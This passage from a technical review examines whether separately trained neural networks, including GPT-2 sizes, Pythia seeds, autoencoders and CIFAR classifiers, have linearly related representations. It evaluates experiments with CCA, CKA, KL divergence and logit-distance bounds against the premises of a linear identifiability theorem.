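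One would expect these trends if longer training, more data and larger networks bring both models closer to the same output distribution. However, Roeder and colleagues did not report how far apart the output distributions were, and larger networks might also develop more similar representations for reasons unrelated to their outputs. Plotting each pair's mean CCA against the distance between its output distributions would test the theorem's premise more directly. Measuring an earlier layer of the same networks would also help, because a general tendency towards similarity should appear there too.

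Nielsen and colleagues found low canonical correlations between some CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random seed.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

For their largest test, Roeder and colleagues ran the four public versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They extracted the representation of every token at the last layer and at three earlier layers. They then applied SVCCA to all six pairs of models at four cut-offs, from 16 to 768 components, and averaged the correlations over the pairs. The models' representations agreed more closely at the last layer than at the earlier ones. Roeder and colleagues report that the last layer's mean correlation approaches 1.0 and call this strong evidence of linear identifiability.

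However, the experiment does not satisfy the theorem's premises. The four GPT-2 models have 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600 dimensions, and even the generalization to unequal widths requires equal output distributions. The larger models predict text considerably better than the smaller ones, so their distributions differ. If the smallest and largest models had equal distributions, 768 numbers would determine all the differences between the larger model's logits, and at least 832 of its dimensions would contribute nothing to its predictions.

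The models also differ in size rather than in seed. This makes the high correlation more surprising, because their architectures differ in detail. But it also means that the experiment does not measure how closely two models' representations agree when their outputs agree, which is the subject of the theorem.

SVCCA makes the result harder to interpret because it leaves out the low-variance directions, where disagreement is most likely. Even the largest cut-off discards more than half of the largest model's representation, and for all six pairs, the comparison omitted directions from at least one model.

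Roeder and colleagues did not report a chance level either. If each sentence counted as one independent input, unrelated representations would have a mean CCA of about 0.08 with 16 components, 0.15 with 64, 0.31 with 256 and 0.55 with 768. If each sentence instead contributed 20 independent tokens, the mean with 768 components would fall to 0.12. The true chance level is probably between these two estimates. A mean correlation close to 1 is well above both.

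The differences between layers are better evidence than any single score. The scores for all four layers use the same models, sentences and number of components, so chance agreement should be similar across layers, apart from differences in how strongly neighboring tokens resemble each other. Any similarity that arises only because all four models read the same text should also appear in every layer. A higher score at the last layer therefore suggests that the shared prediction task moves that layer in particular towards a common linear structure.

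Two other differences between the layers could contribute to the contrast. The models have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, so their last layers correspond, but an intermediate layer of one has no obvious counterpart in another. Pairing intermediate layers poorly would lower their scores. GPT-2 also normalizes each vector just before the final linear map, which affects the last representation but not the stored outputs of earlier layers. Like batch normalization, this can change which directions SVCCA compares. Repeating the test on models of equal depth, with the same normalization applied to every layer, would remove both differences.

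### Two seeds of Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues tested a pair that fits the theorem much better. They compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768 dimensions. The runs share their architecture, vocabulary and dataset. Instead of computing canonical correlations, Nelson and colleagues mapped one model's representations onto the other's and measured the remaining error:

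error = average of ‖f(x) − T(f′(x))‖ / D,

where T is the fitted map and D is the diameter of the representation, the largest distance between any two of its vectors.

They fitted three kinds of map. A permutation can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. A rigid map can rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly scale the representation. A linear map, fitted by least squares, can also stretch different directions by different amounts. If the two models had equal outputs and met the diversity condition, the theorem would imply zero error for the linear map, but not necessarily for the other two.

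| Pair of models | Permutation | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, two seeds | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For Pythia, Nelson and colleagues used "penultimate-layer hidden states". Elsewhere in the paper, "penultimate layer" means the vector that enters the final linear map, which is the representation the theorem covers. The phrase could also mean the output of the second-to-last transformer block, which the theorem does not cover, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.

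Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, but an error of 0.131 is hard to judge because it is a fraction of the diameter, which depends on the two most distant vectors. If the representations form a round Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions, a typical vector lies about 0.6 diameters from the average. A map that ignored its input and always returned the average vector would then have an error of about 0.6, so an error of 0.131 would mean that the linear map explains about 95 percent of the variance. But if a few outliers lie five times as far from the average as all the other vectors, the diameter is at least five times the typical distance, and always returning the average would give an error of about 0.2. An error of 0.131 would then correspond to only about 55 percent of the variance of the ordinary vectors. Reporting R² alongside the error would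 show which case is closer to the truth.

Comparisons within a row do not depend on the diameter. For Pythia, allowing rotations reduced the error considerably, but also allowing different directions to stretch by different amounts reduced it only from 0.150 to 0.131. The theorem predicts only a linear relation, and linearly related representations need not be close to rotations of each other, so most of what the two seeds share is more specific than the theorem predicts. The variation left after the linear fit is either nonlinearly related to the other model or has no counterpart in it.

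Nelson and colleagues report all these errors in-sample, on data that the models had seen in training. A linear map between 768-dimensional representations has 589,824 coefficients, about twice as many as a rotation, so overfitting lowers its error more. With n inputs and independent errors, least squares multiplies the in-sample error by about √(1 − 768/n). Even if no linear map were truly better than the rigid one, overfitting alone would lower the error from 0.150 to 0.131 with about 3,200 independent tokens. Nelson and colleagues do not give the number of inputs in their description of the experiment. They also fitted the map in only one direction, so their results do not show whether it is close to invertible.

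### Why the autoencoders fitted better

The two pairs of masked autoencoders had much smaller linear errors than the language models, even though one pair consists of models of different sizes. This looks odd because the linear identifiability theorem covers Pythia but not masked autoencoders. A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct images from which most patches are missing, and a nonlinear decoder maps its representation to its output. For such models, Nelson and colleagues' own theorem predicts approximate agreement up to a rigid map.

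How Nelson and colleagues extracted the representations may explain part of the gap. For the autoencoders, they averaged the vectors of all patches in an image, but for Pythia they used hidden states and did not describe any averaging. If the mismatch between two autoencoders varies independently from patch to patch, averaging over 196 patches, a common number for such models, divides it by 14. Whatever the patches of an image have in common remains. The averages can therefore match far more closely than the vectors of single patches.

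Overfitting may also play a larger role. The linear map reduced the error of the first autoencoder pair from 0.109 to 0.036. Overfitting alone could produce this drop if there were only about 12 percent more images than dimensions, or roughly 860 images for a width of 768. Averaging leaves one vector per image, so a sample this small is more likely than it would be with tokens. Measuring the error on held-out images would show how much of the improvement is not due to overfitting.

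Pythia may also violate the premise of equal outputs more badly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that small language models trained with different seeds do not converge to the same predictions. The autoencoders' advantage is therefore not evidence against the theorem. The errors are also not strictly comparable between rows, because each row has its own diameter.

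### Aligning runs of generative models

Research on identifiable generative models includes a version of the test that addresses overfitting, using the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to compare individual coordinates. To compute the MCC, one correlates every coordinate of one representation with every coordinate of the other, pairs them one to one to maximize the total correlation, and averages the correlations of the pairs. Applied directly, the MCC tests whether two runs learned the same coordinates up to order and scale, which is a much stronger claim than linear identifiability.

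The test of the linear claim first aligns the two representations with CCA. On the inputs used for the alignment, each canonical combination correlates only with its own partner, so the pairing step changes nothing and the MCC equals the mean of the retained canonical correlations. Applying the same combinations to new inputs makes the MCC a held-out version of mean CCA.

In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) used this procedure on models of images. Their model also takes the exponential of an inner product f(x)·g(y), but it models the probability of an image x given a label y, rather than of a label given an image. They proved that f is identifiable up to a linear map under certain conditions. To test this, they trained the model from 20 random initializations on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fitted the alignment on the first half of the test images and computed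 the MCC on the second half.

They also trained a version of the model without labels, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The representations of the model with labels were more consistent across initializations, with and without the linear alignment. The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia have no such baseline, so it is hard to know how much agreement two networks would show merely because they were trained on the same data.

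The number of dimensions limits what this comparison can establish. On CIFAR-10 the representation has 3,072 dimensions, as many as the image has pixel values. If two such models have equal distributions, each label gives one linear equation between their representations, up to a constant. The dataset's ten labels therefore fix at most ten directions out of 3,072.

Willetts and Paige (2021) report in *I Don't Need u* that Khemakhem and colleagues kept only 20 canonical directions. A high score on the 20 best-matching directions is compatible with complete disagreement in the other 3,052. Choosing these directions reliably is also difficult. Half of the CIFAR-10 test set contains 5,000 images, fewer than twice the 3,072 dimensions, so at full rank and without regularization at least 1,145 canonical correlations equal 1 on those images whatever the data. The 20 directions kept would be an arbitrary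 choice among these. Scoring on new images prevents false matches from raising the result, but the selection may miss true matches.

Willetts and Paige tested whether the guarantee makes any difference. They compared three variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. The first variant receives class labels and is covered by an identifiability theorem, the second learns its own clusters, and the third is the standard model. They trained each variant with ten seeds on several image datasets, using several architectures and representations of 50, 90 and 200 dimensions. They again aligned the runs with CCA in 20 dimensions. All three variants reached similar scores on held-out images. With fully connected networks, the clustering model consistently scored higher than the one covered by the theorem.

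Without the linear alignment, the differences were also small. For fully connected networks with 50 dimensions on CIFAR-10, the MCC was 0.713 for the labeled and clustering models and 0.690 for the standard autoencoder. At 200 dimensions, the labeled model had the lowest score, 0.36, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 for the other two. Across all settings, the labeled and clustering models did not differ significantly (p = 0.42), although both differed slightly from the standard autoencoder.

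These results show that models without any identifiability guarantee can also score high after CCA alignment, so a high score is not by itself evidence that an identifiability theorem applies. They do not refute the theorem, because the labeled models did not satisfy its conditions. Willetts and Paige explain in an appendix that ten classes are enough for at most four dimensions in their setting, and their smallest representation had 50.

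The averages may also be slightly too high. Willetts and Paige write that ten runs give 55 pairs, but ten runs form only 45 distinct pairs. They would get 55 if they also compared each run with itself, which always gives a correlation of 1. Including these comparisons would raise an average of 0.70 to about 0.75. The error would affect all three variants, so it would not change their ranking much.

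### Language models trained with many seeds

The theorem can now be tested much better on language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of Pythia models. With the existing runs, these give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All runs of one size have the same width and vocabulary, and about 150 checkpoints from each run are public.

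Van der Wal and colleagues concluded that representations remain similar across seeds, but they did not fit a map from one model to another. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a weighted mixture of all layers, and found that the probes performed similarly for every seed. Two models can support equally good probes even if only a few of their directions correspond. The probes are also trained separately on each model, so they do not test whether one matrix relates the two representations.

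Their behavioral measurements suggest that outputs differ appreciably between seeds. They measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps and then settled at about 0.5. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers with sudden spikes in training loss. A CCA test should report pairs involving these runs separately, since a low correlation there could reflect failed training.

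Fehlauer and colleagues measured the outputs more directly by computing the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of five of the ten seeds at each size, using 4,662 positions in a text collection. The predictions became more similar until about step 256, diverged sharply until about step 2,000, and then slowly converged again. The larger models converged faster in this last phase. The smallest models' predictions were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start. Predictions converged more for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words.

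If the theorem describes trained networks even approximately, one might expect the last layers of the larger Pythia models to be more linearly related than those of the smaller ones. Nielsen and colleagues proved that KL divergence is not a sufficient measure for this purpose, but it at least indicates where the premise clearly fails. The early peak in similarity is a special case because, around step 256, the models output roughly each word's overall frequency and make little use of the context. The part of the representation that affects the logits then hardly varies between inputs, so the diversity condition fails for centered data. At this stage, two models could have almost equal outputs and still have a low mean CCA.

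*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports correlations above 0.99 between language models trained from different seeds, but these are correlations between tables of CKA scores. Each table compares the layers of one model with one another, so the calculation never directly compares the two models' representations. The result shows that similarity between layers follows the same pattern in each run, which could be true even if no linear map relates the runs' representations.

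*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares representations between runs, using ten seeds for each of three training objectives. It correlates the models' tables of dissimilarities between inputs. An invertible linear map can change these dissimilarities, so a low correlation would not contradict the theorem. However, the study's method of computing confidence intervals, which leaves out one entire run at a time, would be useful in a CCA test. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run appears in nine of them.

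A CCA test on the PolyPythias would also need more text than Fehlauer and colleagues used. The largest of these models has 1,024 dimensions, so unrelated representations would have a mean squared correlation of 0.22 even with 4,662 independent tokens. Reducing this to 0.02 would take about 51,000 independent tokens, or computing the score on held-out tokens.

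## Explaining a low canonical correlation

Roeder and colleagues proved the linear identifiability theorem, so no experiment can refute it. If two trained networks have a low mean canonical correlation, either one of the theorem's premises doesn't hold or the measurement is faulty. The premises are that the networks have equal output distributions and that they satisfy the diversity condition.

Trained networks almost never have exactly equal distributions, and how close they are depends on the measure. The difference in loss is a poor measure. Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi (2024), in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability*, pointed out that two models can have similar, nearly optimal losses and still have highly dissimilar representations. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct output, while the theorem requires equality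 for every output. Two classifiers that both give the correct class a probability of 0.9 can divide the remaining 0.1 very differently among the other classes.

### Permuted clusters

The KL divergence takes all outputs into account. For an input x it is

KL = Σ p(y|x) · log(p(y|x) / p′(y|x)), where the sum runs over all outputs y,

and one then averages over inputs. Each output's weight in the sum is its probability, so disagreements about improbable outputs contribute almost nothing.

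In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues use this weakness to construct two models with arbitrarily small KL divergence, although no linear map relates their representations. They start from a model whose unembeddings all have length ρ and point in different directions. Each representation is closest in angle to the unembedding of its most probable output, so the representations form one cluster per output. They build the second model by permuting the unembeddings among the outputs and moving each cluster along with its unembedding. Every input keeps its most probable output, but the clusters have new neighbors. Increasing ρ in both models leaves the representations unchanged but gives the most probable output nearly all the probability, so the two distributions converge.

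Four outputs in a plane are enough to see this. Let the unembeddings of a, b, c and d point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For each output, let there be one input whose representation has length 1 and points the same way as the unembedding. The other model exchanges the positions of b and c. For the input that belongs to a, the logits of a, b, c and d are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0 in the original model and ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0 in the permuted one. The KL divergence is the same for all four inputs:

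KL = ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)).

It is 0.13 for ρ = 3 and 0.00007 for ρ = 12. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0 for every ρ, because the difference between the representation's two coordinates is the same in both models, while the sum of the coordinates in one model is uncorrelated with the sum in the other. The mean CCA is therefore 0.5 however close the distributions are.

In their simulation, Nielsen and colleagues chose a permutation that almost entirely destroys the linear relation. As they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA stayed at about 0.001.

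The construction requires nearly all the probability to be on one output, whereas language models often spread it over several plausible tokens. When they do, a small KL divergence constrains the ratios between those tokens' probabilities, and each plausible token after the first adds one linear equation between the models' representations. But 20 plausible tokens give only 19 equations, and determining a 768-dimensional representation takes 768. A small KL divergence therefore leaves much of the representation undetermined in language models too, although training may still produce similar representations for other reasons.

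### Two classifiers with equal losses

Nielsen and colleagues observed permuted clusters in trained networks as well. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations, using a standard image network (ResNet-18) for f and a small network for g. The images of each class formed a cluster. Some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbors in every run, but other neighbors changed between runs. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. These two runs had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between them was only 0.55.

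Chance agreement is negligible in two dimensions, and ten classes are more than the three that diversity requires. But the two models' distributions were far apart, with a KL divergence of 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other. That is about half the divergence between a completely certain prediction and a uniform guess over ten classes (2.3). The pair therefore shows that models with equal losses can have very different distributions. It is not an example of dissimilar representations at a small KL divergence, although the permutation resembles the one in the proof.

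An average divergence of 1.1 could come from moderate disagreement on every image, or from near-agreement on 90 percent of them and a divergence of about 11 on the rest. A histogram of the divergence per image would distinguish these cases. In the second case, one could also recompute the mean CCA on the images where the models agree.

### Wider networks

In the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues measured how the width of the hidden layers affects the networks' distributions and representations. The task was to classify points in a plane by their angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. For each hidden width from 16 to 256 units, they trained networks with two-dimensional representations from 20 seeds and kept those with over 90 percent accuracy. Wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations, and closeness varied less across pairs of wide networks.

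Failed runs left among the narrow networks after the accuracy filter cannot explain this trend. With six classes, the filter removed four of the 20 narrowest networks and none of the widest. The result also includes the distances between output distributions, which were missing from Roeder and colleagues' experiment on width, although width could still affect both quantities separately.

Nielsen and colleagues compared the models' distributions using a distance based on the variance of log-probabilities. It rescales the log-probabilities of nearly all outputs to comparable variance and takes the largest remaining discrepancy between the models. They proved that if this distance is ε and the representations have M dimensions, a measure of representational dissimilarity with a maximum of 1 is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions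 and 0.00065 for 768. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

### A guarantee from the logits

The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues replaces this distance with a simpler one. The method first centers each input's logits by subtracting their average over all outputs, which removes the constant that softmax ignores. The squared logit distance d² is the sum over outputs of the squared differences between the two models' centered logits, averaged over inputs. A centered logit equals the log-probability of an output minus the average log-probability over all outputs, so one can compute d² without the weights if the models return probabilities for every output. Computing it from the logits is safer, because very small probabilities can round to zero.

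The paper proves that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where M is the dimension of the representations and μ is the M-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the centered logits. The logits are linear functions of M numbers, so at most M eigenvalues are positive, and μ is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least. With M = 50, μ = 0.5 and d² = 5, the mean CCA is at least 1 − 5/25 = 0.8.

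The proof begins by predicting f(x) from f′(x) with the best linear map. The part of f(x) that remains, the residual, is uncorrelated with f′(x). The logits of the primed model are linear in f′(x), so they cannot reproduce whatever the residual contributes to the logits of the unprimed model. This contribution therefore counts in full towards d². In a direction with canonical correlation ρ, the residual contains a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance. The unmatched variance adds least to d² if the worst-matching directions are also those where the logits vary least, which gives

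Σ (1 − ρᵢ²) μᵢ ≤ d²,

with both the correlations ρᵢ and the eigenvalues μᵢ in descending order. Replacing every μᵢ by the smallest, and using that ρᵢ is at least ρᵢ², yields the bound on the mean.

The inequality for the full list of eigenvalues is often much more informative. Suppose that 49 eigenvalues equal 10, one equals 0.01, and d² is again 5. The simple bound is 1 − 5/0.5 = −9, which guarantees nothing. In the full inequality, losing all correlation in the weak direction uses only 0.01 of d². The remaining 4.99 allows the other 49 correlations to fall by a total of only about 0.5, so the mean CCA must be at least 0.97.

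For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the covariance matrix of the logits has 2.5 billion entries, but we don't need to build it. Its positive eigenvalues are those of the M × M matrix ΣGGᵀ, where G is the M × K matrix of centered unembeddings and Σ is the covariance matrix of f. Both d² and μ tend to grow with the number of outputs, so neither is meaningful without the other. If the final layer has biases, we can remove them by also subtracting from each logit its average over inputs. The bound still holds with the distance between these doubly centered logits.

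A large logit distance does not imply a low mean CCA, even though a small one guarantees a high mean CCA. For example, doubling all of a model's unembeddings doubles its logits and makes its predictions more confident. The logit distance between the old and new models can be very large, although their representations are identical.

The result extends to models of unequal width. If the narrower model has M′ dimensions, d² is at least the sum of the wider model's eigenvalues after the first M′. For the smallest and largest GPT-2, this sum would cover 832 eigenvalues, so computing it would show how far apart their logits must be because of the difference in width alone.

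### Why a small KL divergence guarantees so little

Nielsen and colleagues also relate the two measures of distance between distributions. The squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so models with close logits also have close probabilities. In the other direction, they need a lower limit τ on every probability that either model assigns. If τ is below 1/3, then

d² ≤ 4 (log τ)² / τ × KL.

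With a smallest probability of 0.001, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 191,000. Even a KL divergence as small as 0.001 then only implies that d² is at most 191. In the example with M = 50 and μ = 0.5, the lower bound on the mean CCA would be negative. Guaranteeing a mean CCA of 0.8 in that example would require a KL divergence below 0.00003.

The problem is worse for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smallest token probability is at most 1/50,000 and usually far smaller. Even at 1/50,000, the factor is about 23 million.

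Even a better proof would leave most of this weakness in place. Suppose there are two outputs, and one model gives the rarer output a probability of 0.2 while the other gives it 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.044 and d² is 0.33. If the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001 instead, the KL divergence falls to 0.0004, less than a hundredth of what it was, but d² is still 0.24, because halving a rare output's probability changes the logits about as much as halving a common one's. Nielsen and colleagues use a pair of this kind to show that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable and that only the logarithmic part of the bound could be improved.

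### Students trained on probabilities and on logits

Nielsen and colleagues tested these results with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. They trained each student to minimize either the KL divergence from the teacher, the squared logit distance, or the sum of the absolute differences between logits. They used five teachers per dataset and trained five students per teacher with each loss.

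The synthetic dataset consists of points on spirals in seven classes, and the representations had two dimensions. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs. Its representations had 50 dimensions, and the students were smaller than the teacher. SUB contains generated images of birds in 33 classes, and its representations had ten dimensions. The table compares the KL students with those trained on absolute logit differences. The students trained on squared differences had almost the same mean CCA as those trained on absolute differences.

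| Dataset | Student trained on | KL from teacher | Logit distance d | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 0.046 | 77.0 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic | Logits | 0.006 | 2.85 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 |
| SUB | KL | 0.645 | 373 | 0.787 |
| SUB | Logits | 0.151 | 34.0 | 0.996 |

Accuracy would not have shown the difference. On the synthetic data, all students classified 99.9 percent of the points correctly, and on SUB the KL students were slightly more accurate than the others.

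On the synthetic data and SUB, the logit students also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher, even though the KL students were trained to minimize it. Because the logit students were closer by both measures, we can't tell from these two comparisons which kind of closeness matters. CIFAR-100 is more informative because the KL divergences there were nearly equal, and the students with the smaller logit distance had the higher mean CCA.

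The KL students on the synthetic data illustrate what the 2025 theorem permits better than the CIFAR-10 pair does. Their KL divergence of 0.046 is small for seven classes, but their mean CCA is 0.58. In a plot of one of these students, the clusters again have different neighbors than in the teacher.

It is less clear how much of the improvement the CCA bound explains, because the paper doesn't report μ. The logit students on CIFAR-100 have d² = 289, so the simple bound guarantees a positive mean CCA only if μ is above 5.8.

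SUB also labels each image with one of 33 attributes, such as the color of the breast. The teacher learned both classes and attributes, and a linear classifier could read the attribute from its representation with 92 percent accuracy. The accuracy was 75 percent for the logit students but only 6 percent for the KL students, barely above the 3 percent expected by guessing, although the KL students' mean CCA was 0.79. A mean over ten directions can be that high even when two of them have no counterpart, and it doesn't show which information those two carried. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that if a linear function of the teacher's representation gives the attribute's probabilities through a softmax, some linear function of the student's representation approximates them with a KL divergence of at most a constant times d².

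### Checking the unembeddings too

The theorem predicts that a matrix A linearly relates the representations, and that its inverse transpose relates the differences between unembeddings. CCA on the representations doesn't test the second prediction.

Nielsen and colleagues give an example with eight outputs in two dimensions. The two models have the same representations, so the mean CCA between their representations is 1. Some representations point towards one of the first four unembeddings. The others point midway between the fifth and sixth, or between the seventh and eighth, so that those two outputs are equally probable. The second model swaps the fifth unembedding with the sixth and the seventh with the eighth. For the midway inputs, this leaves the probabilities of the two most probable outputs unchanged, and lengthening the vectors makes the KL divergence arbitrarily small. But the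 mean CCA between the unembeddings is only 0.67, and no single A satisfies both parts of the theorem.

To test both parts together, the paper introduces a dissimilarity called d_rep. As in the proof of the theorem, each choice of a pivot output and M others gives a matrix A, computed from the two models' unembeddings. d_rep is the square root of the average squared distance between f(x) and A f′(x), taken over inputs and all choices of outputs. Unlike CCA, which searches for the linear map that best fits the representations, d_rep uses the maps computed from the unembeddings. If every choice of outputs gives an invertible matrix and the representations span all M dimensions, d_rep is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero.

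There are usually too many sets of outputs to try them all. With 100 classes and 50 dimensions, each pivot allows about 5 × 10²⁸ sets, of which Nielsen and colleagues sampled 200. The KL students on SUB had a d_rep of 3,100, compared with 10 for the students trained on absolute logit differences. On the synthetic data, the KL students' d_rep is 49.5 in the main text and 6.07 in the appendix, but they have by far the largest value in both.

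The size of d_rep is hard to interpret. Multiplying f by 10 and dividing g by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies d_rep by 10. Dividing d_rep by the overall standard deviation of f would remove this dependence on scale, but d_rep would still depend on how A stretches individual directions. It is also sensitive to sets of unembeddings that are nearly linearly dependent. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of logit students had almost the same logit distance and mean CCA, but d_rep was 4.56 for one and 0.66 for the other. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that nearly dependent unembeddings explain the difference.

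A simpler check is to compute a second mean CCA between the unembeddings, using outputs as the samples instead of inputs. The logit-distance bound also holds for this second mean CCA. The sample size cannot exceed the number of outputs, which is not a problem for a language model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. But with 100 classes and 50 dimensions, even unrelated unembeddings would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.51.

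### Coordinates that the output layer ignores

Two networks can have exactly equal distributions and a low mean CCA if they violate the diversity condition. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general construction that appends extra coordinates q(x) to any network's representation and extends the output layer to ignore them. The predictions stay the same for every input, whatever q(x) is.

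In the softmax family, a model's predictions don't depend on a coordinate of its representation if all unembeddings have the same value there. The differences between unembeddings then don't span the whole space, so diversity fails. Suppose two 768-dimensional language models have identical output probabilities, and each has 77 such coordinates, which are uncorrelated with everything in the other model's representation. Then 691 of their canonical correlations are 1 and 77 are 0, so the mean is 0.90. In a ten-class classifier, the predictions constrain only nine directions, so two 512-dimensional classifiers with identical predictions could have a mean CCA as low as 0.02.

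Sevetlidis demonstrated the construction on five image datasets. For OfficeHome, whose images come from several domains such as photographs and clip art, the appended coordinates encoded each image's domain. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the domain from the representation rose from 67 to 100 percent, while the model's predictions did not change. This outcome follows from the algebra, so it does not show that training produces ignored coordinates. Zhou and Klindt's theorem gives a reason to expect them in networks that are wider than their task requires.

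Sevetlidis also shows how restrictions on the network can rule out such differences, for example by requiring the output layer to map different representations to different predictions. A linear layer followed by a softmax does this on the whole representation space exactly when the differences between unembeddings span all M dimensions, which is the diversity condition's requirement on unembeddings.

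If only 691 of the 768 eigenvalues μᵢ of the logit covariance are clearly above zero, either the output layer ignores the remaining directions or the representations do not vary in them. To exclude the ignored directions, one can project each representation onto the span of its own centered unembeddings before computing CCA. This removes directions based on their effect on the logits, whereas SVCCA removes them based on their variance in f.

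In trained networks, the eigenvalues may decline gradually, without a clear gap at which to cut. Regression needs no cut-off. It fits a linear map from f′(x) to the centered logits of the other model, and the score is the fraction of their variance that the map explains on held-out inputs. Ignored coordinates do not affect this fraction, and neither does an invertible linear change of either representation that adjusts the unembeddings to match. In the example with 77 ignored coordinates, the fraction would be 1, although the mean CCA is 0.90. The logits of rare outputs count as much as those of common ones, so the score still tests a stricter kind of agreement than KL divergence does.

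### The order of the checks

It is best to start with the cheapest explanations.

1. Rule out sampling noise and errors. If a held-out score keeps rising as one adds inputs, the sample is still too small. Then compute Σ(1 − ρᵢ²)μᵢ and d² on the same inputs, using the in-sample correlations. The inequality between them holds exactly for any finite set of inputs on which both covariance matrices have full rank. If the sum exceeds d² by more than rounding error, there is a mistake in the calculation, such as misaligned rows or representations from the wrong layer.

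2. Check diversity. Count the outputs, inspect the eigenvalues μᵢ of both models, and repeat CCA after removing the directions that the output layers ignore. If the score rises to nearly 1, the low value came from parts of the representation that the theorem does not cover.

3. Measure the distribution gap. If the correlations are still low in directions that affect the logits, the inequality implies that the logit distance is substantial, even if the KL divergence is small. One can then split d² into the contribution of the residual from the best linear map and a remainder. The remainder comes from differences in how the two output layers use the linearly related part, as when one model is simply more confident. Only the residual's contribution reflects the failure of the linear relation.

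We can test the last explanation directly by continuing to train one network on the logits of the other and computing the mean CCA at several checkpoints. If the logit distance falls far enough below Mμ, with μ taken from the fixed network, the bound implies that the mean CCA must rise. The earlier checkpoints show how closely the two networks' logits must agree in practice before their representations become linearly related.

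## Why CKA can miss or invent a linear relation

Papers that compare separately trained networks often report centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead of canonical correlations. Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for this purpose in 2019, and *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes its linear version as the field's preferred measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt) points out that the common measures give conflicting results even on whether networks that differ only in their initial weights learn similar representations.

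CKA depends mostly on the directions with the greatest variance, but the theorem implies nothing about variance. The predicted linear relation can therefore be absent when CKA is high or present when CKA is low.

### Comparing tables of inner products

Let X and Y again be the centered n × M matrices of representations. The n × n table XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs in one network, and YYᵀ contains those in the other. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long vector:

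CKA = Σ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖),

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 exactly when the tables are proportional. For networks of equal width, this means that one representation is a rotated or reflected copy of the other, up to a uniform scale.

With many inputs the tables are too large to store, but Kornblith and colleagues show that the score also equals

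CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

which requires only M × M matrices.

The two-dimensional models from the first worked example give identical probabilities for every input, and a matrix relates their representations exactly. If the coordinates of f′ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of f has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), and the CKA between f and f′ is 6/√56, or 0.80.

The reason becomes clear when one writes CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of the i-th principal component of f, and let uᵢ be the list of its n values, scaled to length 1. With primes for the other network, Kornblith and colleagues obtain

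CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σλ′ⱼ²).

The inner product uᵢ·u′ⱼ is the correlation between a component of one network and a component of the other. CKA therefore adds up squared correlations, each weighted by the product of the two components' variances.

Whitening makes all the variances 1. The denominator is then M, and the numerator is the sum of the squared canonical correlations, so CKA on whitened data equals the mean squared canonical correlation. The variance weights are the entire difference between the two measures. (For widths p < q, one also has to multiply the mean squared correlation by √(p/q).)

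High-variance directions have much more weight in CKA. If a direction has a standard deviation of 10 in both networks, its squared correlation counts 10,000 times as much as that of a direction with a standard deviation of 1 in both. It would count 100 times as much in the R² of a linear regression, and the two directions would count equally in mean CCA.

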